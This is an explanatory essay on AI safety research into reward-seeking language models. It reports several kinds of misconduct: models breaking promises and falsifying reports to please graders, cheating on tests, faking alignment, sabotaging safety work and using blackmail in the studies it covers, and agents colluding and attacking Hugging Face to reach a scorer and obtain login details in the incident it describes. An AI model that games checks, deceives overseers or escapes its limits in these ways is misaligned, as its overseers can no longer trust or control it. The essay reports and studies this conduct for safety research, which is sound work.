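Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that used RL to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They averaged the results over 14 coding tests and three choices of style. The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the other party was users, the leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. RL had apparently made the model more responsive to its grader rather than to authority in general. The increase was clear on short tasks but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

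Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the team also tested the model in situations where honesty conflicted with finishing the task. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. The team reported how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
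|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more dishonest than the early one when it thought dishonesty would be rewarded, and more honest when it thought honesty would be. A second test, in which the model could escape bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. Good behaviour of this kind may last only as long as the model thinks somebody is grading it.

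The method also detected models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to exploit faulty coding tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), says this difference between the models matches Redwood's impression of how deeply each had learned to cheat.

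Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding situations they tested, because a model might think about its grader when coding but not in ordinary conversation. They can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. On some tests, the models often failed to recall what they had learned. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

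The study's definition is the main limit on what it shows about ambitious goals. The definition covers both a model that values a good score for its own sake and one that wants good scores to avoid modification or gain influence later, since both would follow the grader. The study is therefore good evidence that RL can teach a model to play Cotra's training game and that reward can do more than form habits, but it isn't evidence that the model cares about anything beyond the episode. Breaking a promise in order to finish a coding exercise is a case of misfit, but it isn't ambitious.

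### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported another effect of rewarding results. They used RL to train models on coding tasks whose tests the models could fool. The models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. They faked agreement with their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises the finding cautiously, saying that cheating can lead to such behaviour "in some evaluations".

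Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that had discovered cheating cheated nearly every time.

Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations unrelated to the training. In one, the model is a trading assistant that learns its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can invent a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure where higher is worse. Training brought no such rise in misbehaviour in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

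Anthropic's most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers leave the rewards unchanged but tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this setting. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, and that hacking them counted as "aligned behavior in this case". Jose and Stastny's models still learned to cheat under such instructions, but in other settings they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

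Two other papers show that an instruction can also confine the cheating itself to prompts that include the instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt when the prompt contained a sentence inviting them to, and almost never after the researchers removed it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the instruction's content matters.

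The results don't all agree, however. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. In the RL experiment on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, the models learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned in the first place, so cheating doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour.

Where inoculation works, it hints at what caused the wider misbehaviour. The models earned reward for the same cheating on the same short problems with or without the instruction. If rewarding results had caused the wider misbehaviour by teaching the models to plan for long-term goals, a sentence permitting them to cheat should have made little difference.

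A better explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with deceit and hostility. A model that learns to cheat against its developers' wishes may therefore become more deceitful and hostile, but there is no reason to expect this of a model that cheats with permission. Earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model to imitate examples of insecure code, without rewarding it for results, and it also gave harmful and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations.

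Anthropic's study supports a link between outcome rewards and misalignment, but the mechanism is closer to Amodei's "personas" than to Yudkowsky's planners. A character learned from text can still be ambitious. Inventing a violation to win a bigger role, for example, is a small bid for power. But if ambition arises this way, it depends on what the model has learned to associate with cheating, and perhaps much less on how long or difficult its tasks are. Training on a maths problem with a faulty checker could then be worse than training on a year of running a business honestly.

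Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before RL by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and maintained this view in debate. But when RL taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had not read the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. This suggests that a model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to what it will learn from later training.

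This raises doubts about the result from Højmark and colleagues, who used the same technique to change beliefs. But they measured behaviour after training the model on the documents, with no further training in between, and most of the beliefs were new to the model, such as which quotation marks a grader prefers. Jose and Stastny found that the technique worked predictably when it created a new association but was unreliable when it had to override an old one.

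### Aims that stop at selection

Models that come to care about how they are judged in training need not care about reward in particular. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of motives. A motive is "fit", in roughly the biological sense, if training and selection tend to preserve it, and a fitness-seeker wants fitness itself or something very close to it. It might want to get high reward in the current episode, to have its current action strongly reinforced, or to be deployed by developers to do real work.

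Wanting reward differs from wanting reinforcement because RL credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode and apply it to every action in the episode. An AI that cares only about its current action then behaves the same as one that cares about the whole episode. The two behave differently when developers score steps separately, as MONA does. Redwood Research thinks an AI that cares only about its current action may be safer, because it would be very hard to take over the world in a single action.

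Training might favour fitness-seekers over schemers because their goal is simple and their reasoning is short. "Get a high score" applies to a coding task, a sonnet and a business plan alike. A schemer's long-term goal also applies to every task, but it requires the extra thought that good scores are worth having only as long as they serve that goal. Training never makes use of this condition, so the condition might disappear, leaving an AI that still works to get selected but no longer does so for the sake of a long-term goal.

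This is a reasonable argument about which of two motives would prevail, but it doesn't show that either will appear. Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. A model driven by a loose set of habits could score just as well, and so could one with good intentions, particularly if inoculation lets it earn full reward without losing them.

Fitness-seekers would mostly be easy to satisfy. A company can record a perfect score for an AI using almost no resources, whereas an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would always have a use for more resources. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives this as a reason to consider deals. Developers could promise an AI most of what it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate, which would leave it little to gain by rebelling. The promise might make the AI less useful, though, since it would no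 longer have to work for its score.

Developers might also be able to detect such an AI by honestly offering it control of its own reward inside a sealed-off computer. An AI that cares only about the current episode should accept if it believes the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then decline to deploy it. An AI that wants deployment would refuse and so remain undetected. But if developers keep retraining whatever fails the test, they may end up with an AI that has learned to pass it.

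In the near term, Redwood Research worries most about AIs doing poor work. An AI that aims at a good score puts its effort into what somebody will check, and AI safety research is hard to check. Developers could therefore come to rely on a large body of safety work that only appears to be excellent.

### How a limited aim could grow

Redwood Research also describes ways an ambitious goal could appear after training, in the middle of a job, including by chance. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a goal, and a company makes a million independent runs, the probability that at least one produces it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

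A more ordinary route to ambitious goals is a very ambitious assignment. An agent told to transform an industry has a mandate to affect the world on a large scale, whatever it wanted before. Hard assignments also tempt agents to cheat, and an agent that has hidden one failure may have to conceal the cover-up too, with more to lose each time.

An AI might also reflect on what it wants. Wanting reward makes sense while a training program is recording scores. If the AI finds convincing evidence that nothing is recording scores, it has to work out what its goal now means, and Redwood Research thinks it could conclude almost anything.

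A single agent with a long-term goal might be enough to spread that goal to others through shared memory, messages or code. Long-term goals may gradually become dominant, because an agent that has one has good reason to recruit others, while an agent that wants only a high score on its current task has none. But an agent that cares only about its own score would report a recruiter if reporting earned reward, so developers could gain some protection by using copies of a model to monitor one another.

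All of this is speculation, as Redwood Research says, but it suggests where a beyond-episode goal could come from, which was the weak point in the accounts by Ngo, Cotra and Carlsmith. It is also a different argument from theirs, because the goal doesn't have to survive training. Training on outcomes produces a capable agent that is only loosely committed to its developers' wishes, and the ambition comes from the assignment or from an accident.

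Even a fitness-seeker that never changed could be dangerous if it became powerful enough, because it might seize control of its own reward, as Alex might in Cotra's story. Redwood Research partly shares the common doubt that an AI with such a small aim would take over the world. The risk of takeover depends largely on how long the AI thinks its episode lasts. An AI that is rewarded after an hour's work hardly has time for a takeover, but one that regards its entire deployment as a single episode has enough time.

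### Agents that wanted to pass a test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the agents on a test of computer-security skills and had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra and another METR researcher examined the agents' written reasoning with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), provides the best evidence so far about what agents were aiming for in a serious real incident.

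METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons. Mostly, the agents wanted to pass the test. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test's design, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
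| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computing infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or earlier records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the sorting carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

One detail of the agents' behavior closely fits Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking. The agents worked out the answers to the test within hours, but they didn't just hand them in because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They spent days trying to satisfy this check, which OpenAI wasn't running. An agent that cared about doing the task as intended would have reported that it was impossible.

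The agents' treatment of one another fits less well, because Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to be selfish. These agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the rest. Several thought they had spoiled their chances. One reasoned "Our own utility maybe already near zero" before agreeing to a sacrifice. Such agents had less to lose by being generous, but that doesn't explain all of the generosity, as some agents wrote plainly that they were helping their peers. This is worrying for developers who count on copies of a model to report one another.

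METR found little sign of a goal beyond the test. The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people, though a schemer with long-term plans would have had good reason to hide. They weren't loyal to people either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few held back on ethical grounds, but none tried to alert a human. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

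Two thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or login details, so a limited aim was enough to produce considerable power-seeking. Russell's coffee robot can stop once it has the coffee, but an agent with an impossible task never finishes, and further access might still help for as long as its run continues.
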